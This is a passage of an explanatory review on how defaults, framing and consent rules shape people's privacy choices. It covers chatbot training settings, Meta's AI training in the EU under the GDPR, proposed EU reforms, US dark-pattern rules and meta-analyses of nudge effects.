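Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each participant read 30 short scenarios about someone's ChatGPT conversations going to another organization and rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had been asked for consent, only informed, or told nothing.

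In the baseline version of the scenario, the user is asked for consent, personal details are removed, and a hospital in the United States receives the anonymized conversations to improve people's experience with AI. This version's estimated rating is 41.4, already on the inappropriate side of neutral. The table shows how the estimate changes when one protection is missing.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on the appropriateness rating |
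|---|---|
| User informed, but not asked for consent | −0.4 (could be chance) |
| User not informed | −4.2 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 |
| Personal details not removed | −2.0 |

Leaving people uninformed lowered the rating by about four points, but asking for their consent raised it barely more than telling them did. The standard error of 0.7 makes a difference of more than about two points between asking and telling unlikely. The result is better evidence that people dislike secrecy than that informed consent is important, though Tran and colleagues interpret it as support for informed consent.

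Asking may have had so little effect because participants read that they had been "asked for consent", but not whether they had agreed. Someone who imagined saying no, and then read that the company shared the conversations anyway, had good reason to give a low rating. A scenario in which the user explicitly agreed would be a better test.

Even the four-point effect of being informed is small, about an eighth of the standard deviation of individual ratings (31). Removing all three protections would lower the estimate from 41 to 34, so most of the discomfort was present even with them in place.

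The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, which is hard to take at face value. Participants gave similar ratings whether the conversations went to a charity or an insurance company, and whether they were used for research on AI risks or for advertising. They may object to any sharing, as the researchers suggest, or they may have stopped reading closely. The median participant finished the survey in under 18 minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds for each scenario and its two ratings, even if the other questions took no time.

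The experiment also differs from a real training setting. Its scenarios were hypothetical and described data going to another organization, while a training setting usually lets a company use conversations it already holds. The experiment did not vary any default, so its results can't show how many people would leave a preselected toggle on.

### No published test of the setting itself

As of early December 2026, it appears that no AI company has published the share of users who turn off training on their conversations, and that no one has published a randomized experiment on a chatbot's training setting. Acceptance rates for cookie banners or app tracking can't substitute for this evidence, because those requests concern different data and reach people in different circumstances.

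Anthropic must know how many people switched off the toggle in its pop-up, but it couldn't work out the effect of the default from that number alone. Comparing agreement before and after September 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the company changed the default, the screen and the storage period together. A clean test would randomly give new users a toggle that starts on, a toggle that starts off, or two buttons with neither selected, and keep the wording and storage period the same in each version.

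Such a test could also vary the label. ChatGPT's setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues call *guiltshaming*, an appeal that makes refusal feel selfish. They explain why the label might work but do not test it. Such a label could persuade some users and make others suspicious, as promised benefits may have done in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' navigation app experiment.

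### Agreeing to share what you have not yet written

A Facebook user who puts a price on her list of friends can look at the list first, but a chatbot user usually sets her training preference at sign-up or in a pop-up, and her choice also covers conversations she hasn't had yet. She might agree while thinking about recipes, then six months later describe a symptom she has told no one about, and her earlier choice will still apply unless she remembers to change it.

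Conversations also reveal more than most forms do. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV, who might tell a chatbot about the diagnosis and how they caught the virus. Christakis contrasts a search for "symptoms headache nausea" with a message about the same symptoms, in which a man says that he has had headaches for three weeks, fears a serious illness, hasn't told his wife and can't afford a specialist.

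Most of the chatbots Christakis studied offer a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a single conversation out of training. This works better than one setting for all conversations, but the user has to anticipate sharing something sensitive. A conversation that begins with a question about a spreadsheet formula can turn to the user's divorce. The user can also delete a conversation afterwards. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but the user loses her own copy too.

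The man with the headaches has also told the company that his mother-in-law is ill, but nobody asked her or his wife for permission. Voice modes can also pick up other people in the room. A training setting can at best record the account holder's agreement, so even an active choice by a well-informed user would leave these people without a say.

### Why opting out later does not undo training

Users can change the setting at any time, but they can't reverse all of its effects. When a Claude user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using her new and stored conversations in future training runs. Her data remains in training runs that have already begun and in models already trained. King and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to isolate what any one piece of text contributed to a model.

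A wrong default is harder to undo when the training setting starts on than when it starts off. If it starts off and a user would have been glad to share, she can switch it on later, and the company has lost a few months of her conversations. If it starts on and she would have refused, switching it off later does not remove what a model has already learned from her. A default for marketing emails doesn't have this problem, because the emails stop when the person unsubscribes.

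How much this matters depends on whether a model can reproduce private text from its training data. Christakis describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale who got the model Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3%. Models can evidently store long passages despite their developers' safeguards.

A stranger's conversation would be much harder to extract than the novel. The researchers could use the novel's opening as a prompt, and some of their methods still took many attempts. Someone looking for a private conversation rarely has its first line. Removing duplicate text before training reduces the risk further, and Christakis finds few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing an identifiable person's chats. Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive data and, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*,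 separates conversations from user IDs before using them. The filtering matters more, because removing an ID does not remove a name the user typed.

Users also face the more ordinary risk that a person will read their conversations. All five companies in Christakis's study reserve the right to let people review conversations, and Google can keep reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. King and colleagues cite a press investigation in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users.

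Asking a chatbot about these risks is not much help. In February 2026, Christakis asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then identified training as the main way a leak could happen and recommended precautions. None mentioned the research on models reproducing their training data. Christakis warns that chatbots' accounts of their own data practices are unreliable, so the test mainly shows what a worried user would read.

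### Proposals to change the default

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in default for training on conversations, and they want companies to filter personal information out of chats whatever the setting. Their case for opt-in relies on the general finding that most people keep defaults, not on an exact percentage. If many users keep the default, an opt-out system will enrol some who would object. From King and colleagues' point of view, that is a worse error than leaving out people who would have agreed, because training is difficult to undo.

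The main argument against an opt-in default is that it would reduce the data available for training. Anthropic says the conversations improve both its models and its safeguards, and an opt-in default would exclude many people who have no objection but never open the settings. It could also change whose conversations the models are trained on, which raises the problem of representativeness that Lin and Strulov-Shlain studied with Facebook data. But Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of how much these conversations improve a model, so outsiders cannot weigh the loss of data against the gain in privacy.

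Christakis leaves the general default alone but proposes separating the choice about training from storage time and chat history, so that users who refuse training lose nothing else. For sensitive subjects such as health, he proposes a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of the chatbot with no training, no advertising, short storage and technical limits on who inside the company can read the text.

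Once in Sealed Mode, users would be protected without changing any settings. But they would have to enter it first, and people who discuss their health in the ordinary chat window would still be covered by the ordinary default. Christakis says his proposals need testing. The main measure for this one would be the share of health conversations that take place in Sealed Mode.

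## When a default counts as consent: European law and Meta's AI training

Under European law, whether a company must ask people before training AI on their data depends on the reason it gives for using the data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a *legal basis* for every use of personal data and lists six. A company that relies on consent needs a clear "yes" from each person, while one that relies on its *legitimate interests* can use the data without asking, though people can object. Meta chose legitimate interests when it began training AI models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025.

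### Four conditions for consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Each condition rules out some ways of asking for consent.

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A genuine choice, with no penalty for refusing | Blocking a website until visitors accept tracking | A brighter "accept" button |
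| Specific | Agreement to each purpose | Treating entry to a contest as agreement to tracking | An "accept all" button beside separate choices |
| Informed | Knowing who will use the data and why | A vague or missing purpose | Accurate wording that stresses the benefits |
| Unambiguous | An action that clearly signals agreement | Pre-ticked boxes, switches already on, silence | The order of the buttons |

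The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applies these conditions to websites in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, the guidelines reject *cookie walls*, which block access to a site unless visitors accept tracking, because visitors do not agree freely. A site also cannot defend its wall by pointing to a competitor that has none, according to JD Supra. Global Compliance News (2020) adds that a slider preset to "on" is no more valid as consent than a pre-ticked box.

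A cookie wall changes what happens to people who refuse, so it is not a frame in the strict sense. The GDPR is less clear about some presentations that leave the options unchanged. None of the four conditions mentions a price anchor, for example, or specifies how many clicks a refusal may take. In 2023, most national regulators in an EDPB task force concluded that a banner with an "accept" button but no "reject" button breaks the law, though a few disagreed. The legal status of this design is therefore less certain than that of the pre-ticked box, even though it has the largest measured effect on cookie choices.

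### The Planet49 judgment

The leading case on defaults concerns an online lottery that the company Planet49 ran in Germany in 2013. To enter, people had to agree to advertising from other companies by ticking an empty box. A second box, already ticked, allowed cookies that tracked them on advertising partners' websites. They could untick it and still enter. A consumer federation sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether leaving the second box ticked counted as valid consent.

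The Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies. It reasoned that consent requires an action, and that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the box alone has read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies either. The Court also required websites to tell visitors how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them (IPPT, *Pre-checked checkbox does not validly constitute consent for the use of cookies*, 2019).

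This reasoning resembles the inattention explanation of default effects, but it does not depend on how common inattention is. Even if 95% of the lottery's entrants had wanted the cookies, Planet49 could not have known which entrants did. The ruling would therefore stand even if defaults usually made no difference, as in the 2023 replication of the survey experiment.

In that replication, the wording of the question mattered far more than the default. Planet49 bans the opt-out default. Other parts of the law govern wording, such as the GDPR's requirement of clear and plain language. A confusing label such as "Do NOT notify me" might break that requirement, but an accurate and flattering one probably would not.

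The Court also did not decide whether people agree freely to advertising when they must tick the lottery's first box to enter, because nobody had asked it to.

### How an opt-out default can be lawful

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-part test. Its aim must be legitimate, it must need the data for that aim, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. It also has to tell people about their right to object. If someone objects for reasons relating to their own situation, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. People can object to direct marketing without giving a reason.

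If a photographer ignores a notice about AI training, she has not consented, but the company may still use her public pictures if it passes the legitimate interests test. The practical result is the same as with a pre-ticked box. The Planet49 ruling does not forbid this, because the company does not claim that she agreed. The use is lawful only if the company's reasons are good enough, and her silence does not affect that.

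Public explanations often confuse consent with legitimate interests, another legal basis for using personal data. In 2025 a notice on island.is, the Icelandic government's website, told users that the use of their data would count as approved if they did not object, although failing to object is not approval. Cole (2026) writes in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the GDPR requires explicit consent to use personal data, but consent is only one of its six legal bases.

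### Meta's plan, pause and restart

In March 2024 Meta told its lead regulator in the EU, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, that it planned to train AI models on adults' public posts. In June it emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch calls the email cryptic in *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025). Users had to click through several privacy documents to learn of the training plan. Meta let them object, but the form was so hard to find that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides to it.

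The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, asked regulators in 11 countries to stop Meta's AI training plan. According to The Decoder, noyb complained that the plan's purpose was too broad and the objection form too complicated. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* supported noyb's challenge and encouraged people to opt out before the deadline. The Irish regulator also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June.

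The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, which the board issued in December 2024. The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but it set out general criteria and left individual cases to national regulators. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta said the opinion "affirmed" the legality of its original approach, which overstates what the board decided.

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and comments, as well as people's exchanges with its chatbot, Meta AI. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to the objection form.

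The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists improvements Meta had made by 21 May, including clearer notices, a simpler form that worked inside the apps, and filters to remove some personal information. Users could also keep their posts out of training by making them private. In the statement, the regulator did not declare the training lawful. It required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025.

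Training started on 27 May, six weeks after the announcement. As with chatbot training settings, an objection made after that date affected only future training, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), by Hamburg's data protection authority. The plan covered every public post since a user had joined, so someone who first noticed the message in June could no longer be sure of keeping years of posts out of the training.

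People had shared their posts to socialize, and Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, suggests in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that training AI may not be compatible with that purpose. The regulator also questions whether taking all public content, however irrelevant or sensitive, fits the GDPR's rule that companies may use only the data they need.

### The Cologne ruling

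A German consumer organization, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop the training before it began. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied for an injunction on 12 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May.

On a preliminary review, the court found that Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. It concluded that Meta's interest outweighed that of its users, partly because they had received notice and could object or make their posts private. Meta had also said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

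The consumer organization also argued that Meta was violating the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms combine personal data from different services, but the court saw no violation. PwC notes that the ruling was interim and could not be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and that the organization would have to start full proceedings to get a final decision. Even so, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recommended the court's reasoning as a reference for any company that wants to train AI on customer data.

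Pesch criticizes both the court's reasoning and its procedure. She objects that the court relied on informal statements from a Meta product director and on a short statement the Irish regulator had published the night before the hearing. The director vouched only for the version of the objection form in use at the time, which left open whether earlier versions had recorded objections properly.

Two people who attended the six-hour hearing told Pesch that the judges had leaned toward the opposite ruling. One was involved on the plaintiff's side, but the other was an independent observer. Hamburg's data protection commissioner said in court that he would take urgent action against Meta, but he dropped the plan after reading the judgment, citing the need for a consistent European position.

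A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training. The judges dismissed the application in August 2025 because they saw no urgency, so they did not decide whether the training was legal.

### The dispute over opt-in and opt-out

Meta argues that its models need posts by Europeans to learn the region's languages, cultures and history, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) calls the objection form easy to find and promises to honour every objection. This goes further than the GDPR, which lets a company weigh a person's reasons for objecting. Pesch concedes that Meta gave users more control than its rivals did. Many users of X learned only from a viral post that their tweets were being used by default to train its chatbot, Grok.

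Critics reply that Meta could have asked users for consent. In The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, Schrems estimates that if 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, that would be "clearly sufficient" for its AI to learn the EU's languages.

This argument is legal as well as ethical, because if 40 million volunteers would be enough, Meta does not need everyone else's posts and its plan fails the necessity part of the test. But Schrems gives no evidence for his figure. A tenth of users might supply plenty of text in German but very little in Maltese, and volunteers may write about different things than other users do. Meta does not appear to have published a comparison between a model trained on volunteers' posts and one trained on everyone's. The Cologne court therefore accepted, without any public measurement of the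 difference, that no milder method would work as well.

noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025. The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) quotes Schrems on the possible damages. At €500 for each of 400 million users, they would come to €200 billion, though that assumes every user claims and wins. noyb blamed the risk on Meta's decision to use an opt-out instead of an opt-in system. In November 2026, noyb's public list of its court actions still gave the status of the injunction against Meta as "Planned".

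### How many people objected

Neither Meta nor the Irish regulator appears to have published the number of Europeans who objected. A count of objection forms would leave out people who refused by making their posts private. It also would not separate users who never saw the notice from those who read it and did not mind.

Objecting still took some effort in late 2026. Cole describes Instagram users who went through the menu and the privacy centre to reach a form that asked for their reasons. Meta then emailed them that it had approved their objections. The link in the 2025 notice offered a shorter route, but anyone who missed the notice had to take the longer one. The cookie banner experiments suggest that a few extra clicks can deter most people.

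An objection also has limited effect in private chats. Meta says that it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features, so one person can decide for everyone in it. Pesch found this exception on the objection form in September 2025, but Meta did not update its original announcement to clarify it until March 2026.

A separate dispute began in October 2026, when Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from connected websites to train and improve its products. After protests, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November and removed the word "train". It then put them on hold, as Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. The pause does not cover the training on public posts that started in 2025.

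### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part that delays some deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the changes to privacy law are still under negotiation. On 21 October the member states agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table draws mainly on Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

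| Subject | Commission's proposal | Member states' position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser signals | Websites must obey them, and large browser makers must offer them after four years | Dropped |
| Refusing cookies | One click | One click |
| Asking again after a refusal | Not for six months | Not for four months |
| Cookies without consent | More exceptions, including a site's own audience measurement | More exceptions, including the measurement of ads that involve no profiling |
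| AI training | A new GDPR article names legitimate interests as a legal basis | The same, with a reference to the right to object |

The member states removed the browser-level choice, which did far better than any banner in the model by Farronato and colleagues. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had opposed it because they feared harm to European businesses. Germany also wanted to let websites ask again after three months.

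Companies already rely on legitimate interests for AI training, but the practice is legally contested. The new article would write this practice into the GDPR. It would allow sensitive data, such as health information, in training data only if it was included incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

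Supporters and critics disagree about how much protection would remain. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping the balancing test, so a company could still lose if people's interests outweighed its own. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make such processing automatically lawful, even for people who have never used the company's products. It calls the reference to the right to object empty, because that right applies anyway. The Commission's draft had offered an *unconditional* right to object, so people would not have had to give reasons.

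noyb also writes that the position had Germany's support, whereas Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both could be true if Germany backed the AI article but rejected the package for other reasons.

The definition of personal data matters here too, since the GDPR applies only to personal data. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states and privacy regulators opposed this. The Council kept the wording but added a rule on *pseudonymized* data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom it describes.

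None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the final negotiations begin. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that Parliament's political camps were far apart. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. The Council has changed its stance before. In April 2026 the member states opposed the AI article, and Agence Europe described their decision as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Even after an agreement, countries would have two years to put the Council's version of the cookie rules into national law.

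### American rules on dark patterns

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Most state privacy laws let companies use ordinary personal data until people opt out, and require consent only for certain purposes, such as the use of sensitive data in some states. Several states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, do not recognize consent obtained through a dark pattern.

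California defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Its regulations also require symmetry, meaning the more private option may not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. A company can break these rules without intending to manipulate anyone.

In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency announced a $632,500 fine against the carmaker Honda for several violations, including one involving the cookie controls on its website. Visitors could allow all cookies with one click, but to refuse advertising cookies they had to turn off a switch and then confirm their choice.

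California's definition refers to effects, but the agency could compare the number of steps without having to show how many visitors had given up before the second click. The large effect of hidden buttons on cookie banners supports counting steps, as well as the EU's proposed one-click refusal, although one extra confirmation may matter less than hiding the whole option.

The EU's ban on pre-ticked boxes rests on the principle that consent requires an act. Relying on legitimate interests requires a judgment about whose interests should prevail, which depends partly on facts. The Cologne court counted the notices and the objection form in Meta's favour, and their value depends on how many people saw the notices, understood them and managed to object. There is even less evidence for how long a site should wait before asking again after a user refuses cookies. The Commission proposed six months,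 the Council chose four and Germany wanted three. Muna Turki notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission put forward the package without a full impact assessment.

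## Why frame effects are large in some cases and small in others

Regulators who want to ban some designs and permit others need to know which ones change people's answers most. The studies of consent and privacy report effects from zero to more than 40 percentage points, but they don't all use the same units.

| Case | What changed | What researchers measured | Real stakes? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
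| Survey invitations, 2002 | Default button | Agreement to contact | Yes, minor | Opt-out default: +29 to +33 points |
| Survey invitations, 2023 | Default button | Agreement to contact | Yes, minor | No clear effect (−0.6 points) |
| Photo tagging | Default checkbox | Agreement to be tagged | Participants thought so | Odds 2.4 times as high |
| Gift cards | Card held at the start | Share choosing anonymity | Yes | 42 points |
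| Facebook data | Default | Asking price | 2% chance of a sale | Opt-out default: 10–20% lower |
| Facebook data | Price list | Asking price | 2% chance of a sale | Low list: 31–42% lower |
| Cookie banners | "Reject" hidden | Share rejecting | On some sites | −9 points, from 14% |
| Cookie banners | Button order and colour | Share accepting or rejecting | On some sites | Under 4 points |
| Apple's two prompts | The whole prompt | Stated agreement | No | 25% against 13% |
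| Websites' AI opt-outs | Platform's default | Share opted out | Yes, but not randomized | 60–95% against 2.1% or less |

### Prices and consent rates

Comparing a 20% fall in asking prices with a 30-point rise in consent requires the data supply curve, F(p), which is the share of people who will sell their data at price p. If a frame lowers everyone's valuation by s dollars, consent at price p rises by F(p + s) − F(p), the share of people whose original valuations were above p by no more than s dollars.

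Suppose a company offers people $10 for their data, and a new default lowers everyone's valuation of that data by $5. The default changes the decisions only of people whose valuations were between $10 and $15. If valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $200, 2.5% of people are in that range, so consent rises by 2.5 percentage points. If 40% of people are in that range, consent rises by 40 points, even though the default lowered each valuation by the same $5.

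Most consent requests offer no money, which makes the conversion harder still. If a default reduces the payment people require for their data by 20%, anyone who required a payment before still requires one, so a purely proportional effect would not persuade anyone else to share for free. Yet opt-out defaults do increase sharing without payment. They may also reduce the required payment by a fixed amount, or many people may already see the benefits of sharing as roughly equal to the loss of privacy. The Facebook experiment can't show which explanation is right.

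The size of a frame effect depends on how strongly the frame pushes people toward one option and on how many people are close to indifferent. Few people were close to indifferent in the 2023 survey experiment or the photo-tagging pilot, but many gift card shoppers probably were at $2.

Frame effects that differ in percentage points can be similar in proportion. Hiding "accept" on a cookie banner reduced acceptances by far more percentage points than hiding "reject" reduced rejections, but each option lost a similar share of the people who would otherwise have chosen it.

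### What remains of the default effect after correction

Meta-analyses put results on a common scale, usually *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average d of 0.68 for defaults (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The conversion they used for yes-or-no answers gives about 0.7 for the buttons in the 2002 survey experiment and about 1.0 for the gift cards. For the 2023 replications, it gives 0.24 for organ donation and roughly zero for survey invitations. The 2002 result was typical of the published literature, and both replications were far below it.

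*Publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor publishing studies that found an effect, may explain part of that gap. It inflates the average most when the studies are small. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled about 450 results from more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how choices are set up that leave people free to choose. The average effect size was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. The paper reports signs of publication bias, but its headline average is not adjusted for it.

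Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines two kinds of model. One kind estimates how likely different results were to be published, and the other describes how reported effects grow as studies become less precise. The models that best predict the data get the most weight. In a second analysis, they kept only the most precise result from each study that reported several.

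| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Help with following through | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The structure category also covers changes to the range of options and their consequences, and Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults. They call the evidence for this category undecided. The 95% intervals run from zero to 0.43 and from zero to 0.49, and the second analysis favours an effect by about three to one. If half of a group would agree under an opt-in default, an opt-out default would raise agreement by about 6 percentage points at a d of 0.12, 11 points at 0.23, and 31 points at 0.68.

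In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They nevertheless name defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title. Their source is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose check for publication bias suggested that studies with *larger* effects were missing. But Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. Defaults may well be an exception, but nobody seems to have tested this with the newer methods.

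The near-zero averages are also disputed. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive. The corrections produce averages near zero because they assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the data can be explained without these unpublished negative results. Using the same models that produced the near-zero averages, Replication Index calculates that nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

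Those two figures are less useful, however. Any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, the average of that half depends mostly on the curve's width, and a company or regulator can't choose in advance to get a result in that half. The objection to assuming symmetry is stronger, and it leaves the true average uncertain.

Government trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers can see every result. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared 26 published papers with all 126 eligible trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. The published nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. The median published nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. In the paper's 2022 version, DellaVigna and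 Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

The 1.4-point effect, often cited as the real-world effect of nudging, does not directly measure the effect of defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from both samples, and the agencies' constraints had largely ruled them out anyway. Most of the trials tested reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people.

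More recent work also finds smaller effects. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites an average effect of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for climate interventions. There appears to be no meta-analysis limited to privacy or consent.

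For an ordinary preselected option, an effect of around 10 points is thus a more cautious guess than the uncorrected average of 27 points, but it is still only a guess. The 2025 review describes one default experiment on 11 groups of participants. The effect was significant in ten of them, but it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

### Testing the three explanations

Effort, implied recommendations and reference points each explain some of this variation, and each runs into results that it can't account for.

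Cookie banners are the best evidence for effort as an explanation of frame effects. Most people did not use an option when it was hidden, although reaching it took only a few extra seconds. Implied advice explains this poorly. If people took the layout as a recommendation, putting "accept" on top in a brighter colour should also have persuaded many of them, but it had very little effect. The idea that people treat the default as a reference point doesn't fit well either, because many were wrong about what would happen if they closed the banner.

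*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) also supports inattention as an explanation. It pools four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. Defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more. This would help explain why defaults matter on screens that people want to get past, though extra time also lets people think of reasons to reject the default.

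But effort does not explain the gift card results, since participants could take either card with little effort, and it doesn't easily explain the Facebook prices, which participants had to type whatever the default was.

The gift cards fit the reference-point explanation better, since shoppers who held the tracked card were reluctant to give up $2 to replace it. However, this explanation requires people to know their starting point, so it can't apply to a shop owner who has never heard of the AI opt-out in her website's settings. It also predicts some default effect in the 2023 survey experiment, where people could see the preselected button. The experiment found none, perhaps because a preselected button on a trivial question doesn't make people feel that they own anything.

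That experiment fits the recommendation explanation better, since Chandrashekar and colleagues found a clear default effect only in the question that attributed the default to the state. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. But recommendation can't explain the effect of hidden buttons, and it explains the gift card result poorly, since a shopper seems to have little reason to treat the card she happened to receive as advice on whether she should be tracked.

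Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations directly by having two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to suggest a recommendation, establish a status quo or make switching difficult. Effects were about 0.32 larger for each extra point on the two-point recommendation scale, and about 0.31 larger when there was a clear status quo. Difficulty of switching made no detectable difference (−0.05).

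This does not show that effort is unimportant, because the coders were guessing at what participants thought and the experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these experiments with Chile, where people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box and later needed a notarized statement. The cookie experiment did vary difficulty, and the effect was large. The status quo result is also fragile, since it fell just short of significance in one alternative analysis. Even with all these factors included, most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

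The effect of the Facebook price lists depends on what people infer from a price, and the effect of Apple's two prompts depends on what people understand "track" to mean. None of the three explanations covers these effects, because the default stayed the same while the numbers or the words changed.

### When companies want people to leave the default

In an experiment, nobody phones the participants afterwards to talk them out of the default. The law professor Lauren Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, argues that companies do something close to this whenever a protective default costs them money. She identifies three assumptions behind the use of defaults in privacy policy:

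- People with weak or conflicted preferences will stay with the default.
- Those who truly prefer the alternative, and only those, will switch.
- A company that dislikes the default will have to explain it in order to persuade people to switch, so they will decide with good information.

Willis's main counterexample is American bank accounts. Regulators stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the overdraft service. They expected customers to keep the default, citing the success of automatic enrolment in pensions. Banks responded with letters, phone calls and buttons on cash machines. One bank's marketing warned customers not to "lose" their protection. Willis reports that most of the low-income customers who overdrew often, the people regulators most wanted to help, apparently signed up.

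People who agreed to overdraft coverage don't seem to have been well informed. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, 60% of them said that avoiding a fee for a declined card was an important reason, but there is no fee for a declined card. 64% wanted to avoid bounced cheques, which the opt-in rule didn't cover. Almost half agreed at least partly to stop the marketing.

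When the default suits the company, the same methods keep people in it. American financial institutions may share customers' data unless the customers object, and Willis cites a 2001 figure that put the share who objected at 0.5%. One institution warned customers that it might have to transfer their phone calls more often if they opted out.

Willis contrasts these failures with two successes. Participation was 86% in pension plans with automatic enrolment and 45% in voluntary plans, and employers had no strong reason to push workers either way. Telemarketers strongly opposed the national Do Not Call list, but the government ran the sign-up process, and a company needed written consent before it could call someone on the list. More than 70% of Americans signed up, although the default allowed the calls. She concludes that defaults fail to produce informed choices when a company both cares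 strongly about the outcome and controls how people see the choice.

She based this rule on four cases whose outcomes she already knew, so later cases are a better test. Apple's tracking prompt fits the rule well, because app developers wanted people to allow tracking but had little control over the prompt, and the protective default held for most users. European cookie banners fit too. The law required consent, but websites controlled the banners, and many websites hid the "reject" button.

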